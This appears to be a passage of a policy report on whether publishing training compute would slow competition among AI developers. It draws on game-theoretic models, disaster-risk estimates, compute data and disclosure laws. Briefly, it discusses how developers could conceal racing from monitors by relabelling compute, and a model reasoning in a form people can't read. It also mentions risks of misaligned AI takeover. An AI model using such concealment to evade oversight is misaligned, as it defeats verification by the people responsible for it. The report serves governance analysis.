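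The models also differed from people in what they responded to. A rival's last move best predicted a person's next move, while the best predictor was the gap for GPT-5-nano and the risk ceiling for two of the Gemini models. Claude Opus 5 chose unsafe almost every time when the ceiling was low and almost never when it was high, whereas people hardly distinguished between the 60 and 90 per cent ceilings. Individual people also varied far more than repeated runs of one model. When Pham and colleagues sorted the sequences of play into eleven common patterns, human play appeared in all of them, while 95 per cent of GPT-5-nano's sequences fell into three.

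Pham and colleagues also ran races with three to five players. GPT-5-nano chose the unsafe option 20 per cent of the time when it was leading or tied for the lead and 33 per cent when it was last, as would be expected if the fear of falling behind encourages risk-taking. But when the instructions described the company's executive as highly willing to take risks, it chose the unsafe option more often in the lead (63 per cent) than in last place (50 per cent). Part of this reversal may be an artefact, since a player that often chooses the unsafe option is more likely to be in the lead. When the instructions didn't specify an attitude to risk, GPT-5.4-nano chose the unsafe option about 85 per cent of the time, whatever its position.

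It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested this thoroughly only on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which was not one of the seven. That model recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time, but correctly worked out the current state of the race only 37 per cent of the time and the expected payoffs 17 per cent of the time. Like the human players, the models always saw the state of the race, so this experiment doesn't test disclosure either. Pham and colleagues call their findings exploratory and don't treat the models as substitutes for people.

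### How close the leading developers are

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have usually matched one another's new models within months. They can measure the gap between released models for themselves, but the gap between unreleased ones is harder to see and matters more to a developer deciding how long to test.

A gap of a few months is small if the necessary safety work takes the extra year or two that Amodei would like. If full precautions take one year, a developer that is three months ahead has a lead of only 0.25, or a quarter of the time it needs. If luck plays no part and enmity is at its maximum, that developer would take a quarter of the precautions if the gap were public, compared with half if nobody knew anything. It would need a lead of more than six months to take more than half of them when the gap is public. If full precautions took only three months, a three-month lead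 would allow all of them.

The theories give different predictions for two developers who learn that they are three months apart. If exaggerated fear is the problem, the news would calm a developer that had thought it was a year behind but alarm one that had thought it was a year ahead. Armstrong and colleagues' model predicts severe corner-cutting whatever the developers had believed before. Emery-Xu and colleagues' model gives a risk of 2 per cent if a five-week lead barely improves the odds of winning, and 77 per cent if it makes winning almost certain.

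Fudenberg and Koh's September model gives more reason for hope about close rivals, because its developers can respond to each other's restraint. A leader may even gain by waiting for its rival to catch up, whereas in Armstrong and colleagues' model a leader that waited would lose the lead that lets it be careful.

If one developer were a year ahead, most of these predictions would change. It could take full precautions without losing its lead, and it would know this once the gap was public. A trailing rival might then give up or take more risks, but there is little evidence for either.

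The number of developers also matters, because the leader's safety level depends on its lead over its nearest rival, however far behind the others are. Suppose four developers draw their capabilities at random, with no luck and maximum enmity. If they knew none of these capabilities, each would choose a safety level of 0.25. After disclosure, the leader would choose a higher level only if it were more than 0.25 ahead of the second developer, which happens in 32 per cent of races.

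## The view that disclosure changes little without a binding limit

On this view, disclosure does not reduce the reward for being first, so a developer that knows exactly where its rivals stand may race anyway, and only a limit that binds every developer can remove the reason to race. As Huamani and Chan (2026) point out in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, the leading companies could in theory slow down at any time, but competition and the profit motive stand in the way. When Amodei and Altman called for slower progress in September, both their companies were heading for potentially record-breaking stock-market listings, though OpenAI had said it would not go public that year.

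### What another month is worth

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, works out how strong the incentive to win would have to be to explain a fast race. His model follows three identical developers through a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate the engineering work of machine learning and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer divides its computing between customers, safety research and capability research, which produces stronger models. Safety research always gets 5 per cent, and the developer chooses only the share for capability research, once for the whole period. That share is neither the developer's total compute nor the training compute of any one model.

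Arriving earlier improves a developer's chance of winning a prize, which represents commercial leadership. But a disaster at any of the three developers destroys the future profits of them all. Slower research gives safety knowledge more time to build up, so in Gan's baseline each month of delay makes a disaster less likely.

Suppose one developer considers arriving a month later. The delay costs it 0.25 per cent of its expected profits because money later is worth less than money now, and another 2.5 per cent because its rivals become more likely to win the prize:

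cost of a month's delay = *r* + *κπ*(*N* − 1)/*N* = 0.25% + 2.5% = 2.75%

Here *r* is the monthly discount rate, *N* is the number of developers, *π* (pi) is the prize's share of everything they stand to gain (one half), and *κ* (kappa) measures how much a month's head start improves the odds of winning.

In return, the developer gets a safer industry, but slowing down alone removes only a third of the danger that all three would remove by slowing down together. It therefore accepts the delay only if a month of joint delay would raise the chance of avoiding disaster by three times 2.75 per cent, or about 8.3 per cent (from 50 to 54 per cent, for example). If one rule slows all three equally, nobody's chance of winning changes. Another month is then worthwhile if it raises the chance of avoiding disaster by at least 0.25 per cent, which is one thirty-third of the increase needed when a developer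 slows down alone.

A published compute figure changes none of these terms. In equilibrium, each developer already knows how fast the others will go, so it would learn nothing from the figure.

### Eighteen months or sixty-nine

The table gives Gan's main results.

| | Compute for capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
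| No prize for arriving early | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule, any delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The first row is an assumption. The 18 months, the 75 per cent and the number of companies come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan describes them as judgements. His earlier paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), explains that 18 months is the group's estimate for developers that keep their usual allocation of compute and face no regulation. Gan also took the 50 per cent share as given, then set *κ* so that racing developers would choose it. His model therefore shows how much a head start would have to matter if rivalry caused the speed, and what would happen without rivalry, but it can't show that rivalry is the cause.

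The tiny share under the common rule follows from how the model treats compute. Each developer's compute doubles every six months, and quadrupling the compute for research only doubles its pace. With the share in per cent, Gan's formula becomes:

takeoff period in months = 12 × log₂(1 + 1.83 × √(50 ÷ share))

Halving the share from 50 to 25 per cent adds only four months. To stretch the period to 69 months, developers have to cut research to almost nothing. By the end, each has about 2,900 times the compute it started with, so even 0.06 per cent of that is more than its entire original stock. Nobody knows whether compute could keep doubling for that long, but if it did, a rival who saw only total compute would see rapid growth throughout a drastic slowdown.

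Because the two causes of racing multiply each other, the share of the danger Gan attributes to the prize depends on which cause he removes first. Removing the prize first lowers the risk from 75 to 12 per cent, closing 91 per cent of the gap between racing and the common rule. If he first makes each developer count all the danger its own research adds, the risk falls to 33 per cent, and removing the prize then closes only the remaining 39 per cent of the gap.

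| Assumed risk at full speed | Prize removed first | Prize removed second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 91% | 39% | 65% |
| 25% | 69% | 20% | 44% |

The lower figure of 25 per cent is one forecasting group's estimate of the chance that misaligned AI takes over by 2100. If the assumed risk is below about 12 per cent, impatience and disregard for others' losses are enough to explain the race in the model, without any prize. Surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of only 5 to 10 per cent. Gan replies that his figure should be higher than these estimates because it assumes that a full-speed takeoff happens. People who think the danger is small will still find little support here for the claim that the prize drives the race.

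### When one developer holds back

The model comes closest to testing disclosure in a case where one developer commits to a lower share of capability research and the other two, knowing exactly what it has done, choose their best response. If the first developer cuts its share to 0.06 per cent, its rivals cut theirs from 50 to 35 per cent, and the risk of disaster falls from 75 to 57 per cent. That is 27 per cent of the reduction that would come from a rule holding all three to 0.06 per cent. A cut to 10 per cent achieves 30 per cent of the reduction from a common 10 per cent rule.

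So visible restraint slows rivals in this model, but only partly. The effect of a small cut depends on how much the prize is worth compared with the business that each developer keeps whether or not it wins. Rivals slow down if the prize is worth more than three times that business and speed up if it is worth less. Gan's baseline sets the ratio at exactly three, so a small cut doesn't change rivals' pace.

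A joint pledge would also collapse. Once all three had slowed to the common share, each would gain by speeding up again.

### Publishing findings and counting chips

Gan distinguishes between two policies that people often call transparency. If every developer published its capability findings at once, all of them would work from the same knowledge and advance together. A discovery would then not improve the discoverer's chance of winning. It would also move every developer closer to danger, so the discoverer would have to weigh all of that added danger. In this ideal case, developers would slow down as much as they would under the common rule.

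Monitoring how much compute a developer spends on safety does not make its findings public, so a closely watched developer can still get ahead by working faster. Similarly, a training compute figure may show how large a rival's run was, but it does not reveal the methods that made the run worthwhile.

Bostrom feared that publishing algorithms would make the race closer, but in Gan's ideal case all the developers finish on the same day, so none of them gains anything by skipping safety work.

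In practice, publication would fall somewhere between the two. By Gan's formula, holding back findings for one month would improve a developer's odds against each rival by about 8 per cent, and holding them back for six months would improve those odds by 57 per cent. Developers could also keep some research private, and foreign rivals could read whatever the others published.

### An accord without a speed limit

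On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip company Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the accord has four layers of oversight: each company should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and put an independent board committee in charge of the results. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that it does not provide for a common government-appointed auditor or a single testing method.

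In Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former member of the government committee that screens foreign investment points out that the companies in the accord "believe" that each of them "should" adopt its four layers. They use the firmer word "will" only for a promise to meet regularly and set safety standards. The writer's larger complaint is that the accord leaves the companies' commercial incentives unchanged.

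Gan's model supports the same complaint. The accord has no penalties and doesn't mention speed, so a developer gains as much as before by arriving early. The audits might still make the race safer. If they led every developer to raise its safety share from 5 to 25 per cent, the risk of disaster would fall from 75 to 54 per cent. But developers would also raise capability research from 50 to 75 per cent of their compute, leaving less for customers. Under a common rule, the same safety share would reduce the risk to 4 per cent. If the audits instead made safety research more productive, developers would go faster and lose between 26 and 34 per cent of the gain.

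The accord is weak evidence about disclosure. It doesn't require companies to publish their audit results, so rivals may learn nothing from the audits. The companies also couldn't easily add a speed limit at their regular meetings, because of the antitrust risk that Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* describes.

### If developers could respond

In Gan's model, developers choose their research share once and can't change it in response to what they learn later. The model is therefore a poor test of whether disclosure matters, and Gan accepts that the result could be different if strategies changed over time or if rivals could see a developer's lead.

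His own payoff formula shows how much could change. In his baseline, the business that each developer keeps is worth 1 and the prize is worth 3. The values below come from applying the formula to these figures and the disaster risks he reports.

| What the three developers do | Expected value |
|---|---|
| All keep to the common rule (0.06%) | 1.6 each |
| One moves to 5% and the others don't respond | 2.7 for the one that moves |
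| One moves to 5% and the others match it at once | 1.1 each |
| All race (50%) | 0.5 each |

In Gan's model, a pledge fails because a developer gets a payoff of 2.7 from cheating unseen but only 1.6 from keeping the pledge. If the others would see the cheating and match it at once, cheating would yield 1.1, so the developer would do better to keep the pledge. Disclosure could therefore support restraint even though the prize is unchanged, as it can in Fudenberg and Koh's September model.

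For this reply to hold, developers would need to react quickly and to see one another's research shares, which they can't work out from total compute or the size of the last training run. At full speed, the second half of the progress in Gan's takeoff period happens in the last three months, and three-quarters of the danger falls in that half. Annual figures would be useless by then, and even quarterly ones might arrive too late.

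### A limit also needs disclosure

People who want a binding limit still have to explain how anyone would know that a developer had broken it. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, takes up this problem for two countries that agree to pause. One leads, and the other is six months behind. Each gets 2.5 if both keep the pause and 1 if both race. A country that advances in secret gets 3.2 if it succeeds, but if the other catches it in time and resumes work, it gets 1. If *q* is the chance of being caught in time, cheating doesn't pay as long as:

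*q* × 1 + (1 − *q*) × 3.2 ≤ 2.5, which means *q* ≥ 0.32

A one-in-three chance of detection is enough to deter a country that weighs the odds this way, but a country that cheats regardless would go undetected about two times in three.

The agreement becomes harder to keep as compute grows. Both countries keep adding chips during the pause, so a secret programme that starts later needs less time to catch up. The trailing country would need 12 months to draw level if it started at the beginning of the pause, but less than six if it started after two years, even though the visible gap between the countries hasn't changed. The other country then has less time to notice, and faster detection costs more. In Gan's example, after 18.9 months the cost exceeds what either country would pay. The agreement could last 31.8 months if monitoring cost half as much, but would never begin if it cost twice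 as much.

These dates depend on payoffs and costs that Gan chose for illustration, and his players are countries, which may have more at stake than companies. The link between the growth of compute and how long an agreement lasts is more general. If compute doubled every three months instead of six, the agreement would last only 10.9 months. A player with figures for a rival's total compute could thus tell how quickly the time to respond was running out, even if it couldn't tell whether the rival was cheating.

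### Two plans that start with transparency

Two proposals from August 2026 present transparency as groundwork for limits. Fist, Khan and colleagues set out the more cautious one in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, written for the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. They aren't sure that pacing AI development would do more good than harm, but they want the government to be able to do it. The government would set thresholds for when automated AI research becomes dangerous and give any company that crossed one incentives to move resources out of the riskiest research.

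To prepare for this, Fist and colleagues want companies to publish more about what drives AI progress and how much of their own research they have automated. They oppose requiring this disclosure by law and would limit mandates to matters such as risk management and safety incidents. They also want faster work on technology that would let parties who distrust each other verify an agreement.

They defend publication partly because they think most frontier companies in the United States and China probably already understand the general technical trends. If so, the public and the government would learn much more from it than rivals would, and it would neither slow the race nor speed it up. Voluntary disclosure is also not enough to support a limit, because a limit needs figures from every company, and a company with something to hide can stay silent.

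The AI Futures Project's Plan A, which Gan uses as his test case, goes much further. In it, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race, pause frontier development in 2035 and restart it in 2040. Under the group's preferred version of transparency, nearly all AI research would become public at once. Companies would train and experiment only in special data centres, where monitors from both countries would log their work. The models' learned parameters and a few other secrets would stay inside the centres.

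This is close to Gan's ideal case, and the group defends it similarly. Its example is a model that reasons in a form people can't read. Many researchers think this would make AI less safe, but each company has a reason to study it in case a rival does. If all research were public, a company could see that no rival was studying it, and would gain no lasting advantage by studying it itself.

Even so, the group doesn't rely on openness alone. The two governments would also limit the rate of algorithmic progress directly, with transparency as a backup. Openness would let secret projects copy what they read. The group guesses that about two-thirds of new algorithmic progress would leak, compared with 14 per cent if researchers worked in sealed facilities, though it says it has no security expertise. It accepts the leaks because it worries more about badly designed regulation than about secret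 projects.

The group also considers banning large-scale AI research altogether, which would require far less disclosure. Governments could enforce a ban with compute declarations and physical inspections, without seeing anyone's algorithms. A limit that slows research without stopping it is harder to enforce, because inspectors must find out what the chips are used for as well as count them.

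## Whether training compute tells rivals what they want to know

How useful a training compute figure is to rivals depends on how well it shows what they need to know, and the arguments about disclosure differ on what that is. If developers race because they overestimate one another, the figure has to show whether a rival intends to race. If each will slow down once the others do, it has to show a change of pace soon after it happens. If the danger comes from close rivals, it has to show how far apart the developers are, including in models they haven't released.

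### The case for counting compute

A large training run is hard to fake because it costs so much. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, price an hour on one data-centre chip at $1.50 to $3.00. At those prices, running 100,000 chips for 100 days would cost $360 million to $720 million. The chips also need buildings and electricity, which outsiders can partly see. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, argues that this visibility made the field fairly transparent while developers improved their models mainly by scaling up pretraining. Regulators could track chips and energy to see who was scaling up and roughly predict what a larger run would produce.

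Large differences in training compute are strongly linked to differences in capability. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) studied 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They compared scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, and separated the effect of compute from the effects of methods shared by all developers, methods particular to one developer, and anything peculiar to one model. Compute accounted for 77 per cent of the performance of the best early model, Meta's Llama 2 70B, and 88 per cent of that of the best late model, OpenAI's GPT-4.5.

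The second percentage depends on a website's guess at the compute used by GPT-4.5, whose developer publishes no figure. Mertens and colleagues use that estimate, about 4 × 10^27 FLOP. tmychow's blog post *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting* gives GPT-4.5 ten times the pretraining compute of GPT-4. Rahman and colleagues imply about 2 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4, so GPT-4.5 would have used only about 2 × 10^26. With that figure and the same coefficients, compute would explain about three-quarters of the improvement from Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5, compared with more than 100% in the published analysis. Compute remained the largest factor when Mertens and colleagues left out the website's figures, so their main finding probably survives. But the two estimates for this prominent model differ by a factor of twenty, a disagreement that a figure from its developer could settle.

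### Telling close rivals apart

Rivals need to compare models that are much closer together than those two. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) combined results from 38 tests into a single capability scale. The ten best models, which included some from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, were within about 0.2 units of one another. The frontier was advancing at 0.55 units a year, so less than five months of progress separated the best model from the tenth.

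Ho and colleagues also estimated how capability rises with compute when the methods stay the same:

capability = 0.168 × ln(training compute) + a constant

By this formula, a gap of 0.2 units corresponds to a difference in training compute of exp(0.2 ÷ 0.168), or about 3.3 times. To rank the leading models using compute, a rival would need to know each model's training compute and relative efficiency to well within a factor of three.

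An honest declaration would tell rivals how much compute a developer used, but the efficiency with which models use compute varies widely. Mertens and colleagues compared models from the same developer, adjusting for release date, and found that a model at the 10th percentile of efficiency would have needed 41 times as much compute to match one at the 90th. Average efficiency also differed between developers by up to 61 times, but the largest gap was between Microsoft and small developers. The paper's coefficients put OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI within about a factor of two of one another, though the estimates for all but Google are very uncertain.

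Suppose two developers are equally efficient on average, but their individual models vary as widely as this, following a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. A developer with twice its rival's compute would have the better model 63 per cent of the time, rising to 70 per cent with three times the compute and 87 per cent with ten times. The data include small and specialised models, so comparisons between flagship models are probably more reliable. Even so, a developer that learned a rival's training run was twice the size of its own would have only weak evidence that it was behind.

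### A smaller run in a faster race

OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which came out that February, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). GPT-5 was still better at many tasks, such as coding and search. Earlier generations of GPT had each used about 100 times the compute of the one before.

The change came from post-training, the phase after pretraining, and especially from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever worked. Until late 2024, developers typically used 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. New techniques then let them reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining compute. In Epoch AI's illustration, a model that would have needed $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training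 now needed $20 million of pretraining and the same $2 million of post-training.

GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, and Epoch AI thinks OpenAI chose the smaller run under pressure from competitors. Anthropic's models had been beating OpenAI's at coding, and applying the new techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5 would have taken too long. OpenAI's spending on research compute was still growing, from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. A rival watching only training compute could have mistaken the smaller run for pacing. In the assurance game, a developer that initially thinks its rival is equally likely to be pacing or racing slows down after seeing a small run only if such a run is more than twice as likely from a pacing rival as from a racing one. GPT-5 is evidence that racing developers sometimes choose small runs too.

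Rivals can also draw the wrong conclusion from a large run. xAI's Grok 4 had more pretraining than any earlier model, but according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5. Epoch AI found a similar pattern among leading models. Most of those released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its compute, even though the largest training runs were growing about fivefold a year, which amounts to 56-fold over that period.

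This may have been a temporary break in the trend. By one estimate that Epoch AI cites, developers could increase the compute for reinforcement learning tenfold every four months. If it started at 1 per cent of pretraining compute, it would match pretraining after eight months, and further increases would noticeably raise the total. Epoch AI therefore expected GPT-6 to use more compute than GPT-4.5. However, a declared figure would capture this growth only if it included post-training.

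Reinforcement learning also makes FLOP a poorer measure of effort. The model spends much of the time generating attempts, which uses chips less efficiently than pretraining. Denain and Wu assume that chips reach 15 to 35 per cent of their top speed in pretraining and 5 to 20 per cent in reinforcement learning. If a developer moved its chips from pretraining at 25 per cent to reinforcement learning at 10 per cent, its declared compute would fall by 60 per cent even though it used the same chips for the same time.

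### Research outside the final run

Most research compute never goes into a final training run. When the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026, they had to disclose what they spent on computing for research. Denain and Wu compared these totals with the estimated cost of the models each company released. Final runs took 22.6 per cent of the spending at MiniMax and 12.3 per cent at Z.ai, compared with 9.6 per cent at OpenAI in 2024. The rest went on experiments, generating training data and unreleased models. The share for final runs would be larger if measured in operations instead of dollars, because chips sit idle more often during experiments.

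This leaves a lot of room for a developer to appear to slow down when it hasn't. Suppose it spends 100 units on research compute, of which 10 go to the final run. It then halves the next run to 5 units and increases everything else by a tenth, from 90 to 99. Its published figure falls by half, while its total research compute grows by 4 per cent.

Serving customers takes another large share. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and inference in 2025. If final runs still made up about a tenth of research compute, they used about 5 per cent of the company's total.

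A developer's training compute figure can also leave out the compute used to train other models that generated its training data. According to Anthropic, MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges with its model Claude, which MiniMax could use as training data. Much of the value of such data comes from the compute used to train Claude, which MiniMax's figure would not include. The same problem arises when a company uses its own large model to generate training data for a smaller one. Epoch AI considers it an open question whether the smaller model's training compute should include the larger model's.

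### How quickly a figure goes out of date

The same amount of compute produces a more capable model each year, because developers find better algorithms and data. If the compute needed for a given result falls by a factor of 3 each year, a training run of 10^26 FLOP next year will match one of 3 × 10^26 FLOP today. If it falls by a factor of 16, the same run will match one of 1.6 × 10^27 FLOP today.

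Published estimates of the yearly gain cover an even wider range. At the low end, Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* finds a gain of about 1.6 times when data and model size stay fixed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives 2 to 6 times, citing a 2024 study. In 2025, Amodei guessed about 4 times, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. Ho and colleagues estimate 6 times, but their result ranges from 1 to 50 times depending on which family of models they use to measure the effect of compute. At the high end, *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a 2025 post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, finds gains of 16 to 60 times.

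| Estimate | Yearly gain in efficiency | What a run of 10^26 FLOP next year would match today |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | 1.6 times | 1.6 × 10^26 |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | 2 to 6 times | 2 × 10^26 to 6 × 10^26 |
| Ho and colleagues | 6 times (range 1 to 50) | 6 × 10^26 (10^26 to 5 × 10^27) |
| MIRI | 16 to 60 times | 1.6 × 10^27 to 6 × 10^27 |

The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Gundlach's estimate excludes gains from better data, which may account for most of the total gains, according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. MIRI's includes post-training and follows the most efficient models of each period, so it measures how little compute a developer needs to match what others have done.

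Algorithmic efficiency may not improve at a single rate across all scales of training. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports experiments in which some innovations helped large runs much more than small ones. At 10^16 FLOP, a tiny amount by current standards, a decade of progress might have improved efficiency only 20-fold, compared with a widely used estimate of 22,000-fold. If this pattern holds at the frontier, a new method helps the developers with the most compute most, and a gap in declared compute could understate the gap in capability.

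Progress in methods that every developer shares does little to distort a comparison between two runs in the same month. It matters more when the runs are a year apart or one developer keeps a method secret, and it matters most for pacing. Ho and colleagues estimate that with training compute held constant, better methods alone would still raise capability by about 0.3 units a year (range 0.1 to 0.5), more than half of the actual rate of 0.55. Developers could therefore all freeze the size of their training runs, prove it to one another, and still advance at between a fifth and nine-tenths of their present speed. Freezing their experiments too would probably slow progress further, but figures for final runs wouldn't show whether they had done so.

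### What rivals can already work out

Developers already know a lot about one another's total compute. OpenAI has disclosed the power capacity of the data centres it uses, which rose from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 0.6 in 2024 and 1.9 in 2025. Chip makers report sales, and Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of the chips it makes for Google in the third quarter of 2026. Satellite images can show a data centre being built, and Epoch AI's *Epoch impact report 2025* describes using permits and other records to track how much power and compute a site will have.

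Epoch AI used evidence like this to estimate how much compute five developers were using at the end of 2025, measured in the equivalent number of Nvidia H100 chips.

| Developer | Median estimate | 90 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
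| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

The developers make such estimates themselves. An internal OpenAI memo put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). That is about three-quarters of OpenAI's own capacity, close to the ratio in the table. Epoch AI used the memo as evidence when it estimated Anthropic's compute in May, so the agreement is weaker confirmation than an independent estimate would be.

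Some AI developers rent computing from their rivals. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, equivalent to about 300,000 H100s, and part of Colossus 2. Google supplies computing to both Anthropic and OpenAI. A supplier knows how many chips its customer has rented, though contracts may limit which of its employees can see how the customer uses them.

Outside estimates are less reliable for China, where some chips may be smuggled in. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, a gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips.

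Rivals know much less about how a developer divides its compute than about how much it has in total. If OpenAI had put all the chips it had at the end of 2025 into one run for 100 days, at 35 per cent utilisation, the run would have reached about 5 × 10^27 FLOP. With 5 per cent of the chips, it would have reached about 2.6 × 10^26. So even an outsider who knew the total exactly would be uncertain about the size of the run by a factor of twenty. A declared training figure would remove that uncertainty, and it would be most useful while the model was still in training, because rivals couldn't yet test it.

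Public estimates for individual models were already patchy before 2026. Of the 70 new models in 2023 that Epoch AI considered notable, only 44 had a known compute figure, according to its *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025). The first model it estimated at more than 10^26 FLOP was xAI's Grok-3, from February 2025. Later that year, estimates of xAI's largest training run ranged from about 10^26 to 10^27 FLOP, Transformer reported.

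Less public information is available on the closed models of 2026. In May, Epoch AI acknowledged that it had limited data on the training compute of closed frontier models since early 2025. Its September estimates are for each developer's total compute, so they don't show how much compute went into training a 2026 flagship such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Training compute is easier to estimate for developers that publish their models, as MiniMax and Z.ai mostly do, but even these estimates can be imprecise. Denain and Wu put the training cost of MiniMax's video model Hailuo 02 at between $5 million and $51 million.

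### What developers could disclose instead

Developers could declare their total compute, but rivals can already estimate it fairly well. The total is also a poor measure of pace. In Gan's model, it keeps doubling even after developers have cut capability research to almost nothing. Plans for future capacity give earlier warning of what a developer could do. OpenAI forecasts internally that its data centres will exceed 10 gigawatts in 2027, but that capacity could serve larger training runs, more customers or both.

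The share of compute that goes to capability research would be a better guide to pace, but outsiders can't easily estimate it. Rivals would also need to know total compute, though. Epoch AI reports that a smaller share of OpenAI's compute went to research in 2025 than in 2024, yet the company's projected spending on research compute rose. It is also hard to decide what counts as research. A model practising problems in reinforcement learning does much the same computation as one answering customers. A developer that uses its own models as researchers could classify that compute as either inference or research. An experiment that makes a model more reliable may also make it more capable, so rivals could reasonably disagree about how much of it was safety work.

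Internal test results come closest to showing how developers compare, because they cover unreleased models and reflect better methods as well as larger runs. But a single score can hide differences between developers. Ho and colleagues found that some of Anthropic's models did better on a coding test, and worse on one involving images, than their overall capability predicted, while some of Google's did the reverse. Test results would also give close rivals the information that, in Armstrong and colleagues' model, can lead them to cut corners on safety.

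Benchmark scores are also slow to show a change of pace. In simulations with a realistic amount of noise, Ho and colleagues' method took two to three months to detect a doubling in the speed of progress. When there was no acceleration, the method still reported one 38 per cent of the time on average. Developers who had agreed to race at the first sign of cheating could not safely act on such a signal alone.

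Rivals would learn more from figures for research compute and test results together than from either alone. If a developer reported halving its research compute and its scores then levelled off, rivals would have fairly good evidence that it had slowed down. If the scores kept climbing at the old rate, the developer might have found a more efficient method, or it might be labelling some of its research as something else.

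## Who is told about training compute today, and whether the figures could be believed

The developers of the largest models rarely tell outsiders how much training compute they used. Where the law requires a figure, developers report it to officials, and rivals never see it. Even if developers published their figures, rivals would need to know what each figure included and whether it was true.

### What developers publish

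OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, from March 2023, gave no figure for training compute, citing competition and the safety implications of large models. That October, Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) quoted Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher, as saying that companies building such models were becoming less transparent. OpenAI's two reasons explain why it would keep the figure from rivals and the public, but they are weaker reasons for keeping it from a regulator or auditor bound to secrecy.

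The index that Bommasani helped to create now scores 13 companies on 100 items of information about their main models, and nine of those items concern compute. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) found that only IBM and Writer, a company that sells AI to businesses, disclosed the compute for their final training run, and only they disclosed the total including research. Google and xAI each disclosed one of the nine items, and OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed none. The most secretive developers made the models that Epoch AI estimates used the most compute.

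The openness of IBM and Writer doesn't show that a frontier developer could publish its figures without helping its rivals, because both companies have less to lose than the leaders. IBM estimates that its Granite 3 8B model cost $10 million in total, which is less than 3 per cent of the price of running 100,000 chips for 100 days. Wan and colleagues suggest that companies may see compute as a competitive advantage, but they attribute much of the variation in disclosure to choice, since some companies disclose almost everything and others in the same market almost nothing.

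A developer can also reveal its compute without giving a total. DeepSeek disclosed how long its final run took and which chips it used, so outsiders can estimate the total by making an assumption about how much of the chips' capacity was used. AI21 Labs, an Israeli company, gave a figure of 6 × 10^23 FLOP in 2024 but none in 2025.

The average score on the index fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025, but the fall is hard to interpret because only nine of the 100 items stayed the same between the two editions. The number of companies that prepared their own reports fell from 14 to seven, which is a clearer sign of waning interest. The 2025 edition still appears to be the latest, since Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) reported that edition's results as current in October 2026.

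### Laws that use compute as a threshold

Lawmakers in the United States and Europe have written training compute into several sets of rules, mostly to decide which developers have other duties.

| Rule | Threshold | Who receives information | What rivals can learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (October 2023 to January 2025) | 10^26 operations | The federal government | Nothing |
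| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | The European Commission | At most, that a model is on the list of those with systemic risk |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning | The public, for safety documents; a state office, for serious incidents | That a model passed the threshold |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | 10^26 operations | The public, for safety documents; the state, for serious incidents | That a model passed the threshold |

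The executive order, which President Biden signed and President Trump revoked, also covered hardware. According to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), companies had to report the existence and location of any computing cluster with a theoretical peak above 10^20 operations per second. Roughly 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips reach that threshold, and at 35 per cent utilisation they could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about 33 days. The order also required US cloud companies to identify foreign customers who were training highly capable models.

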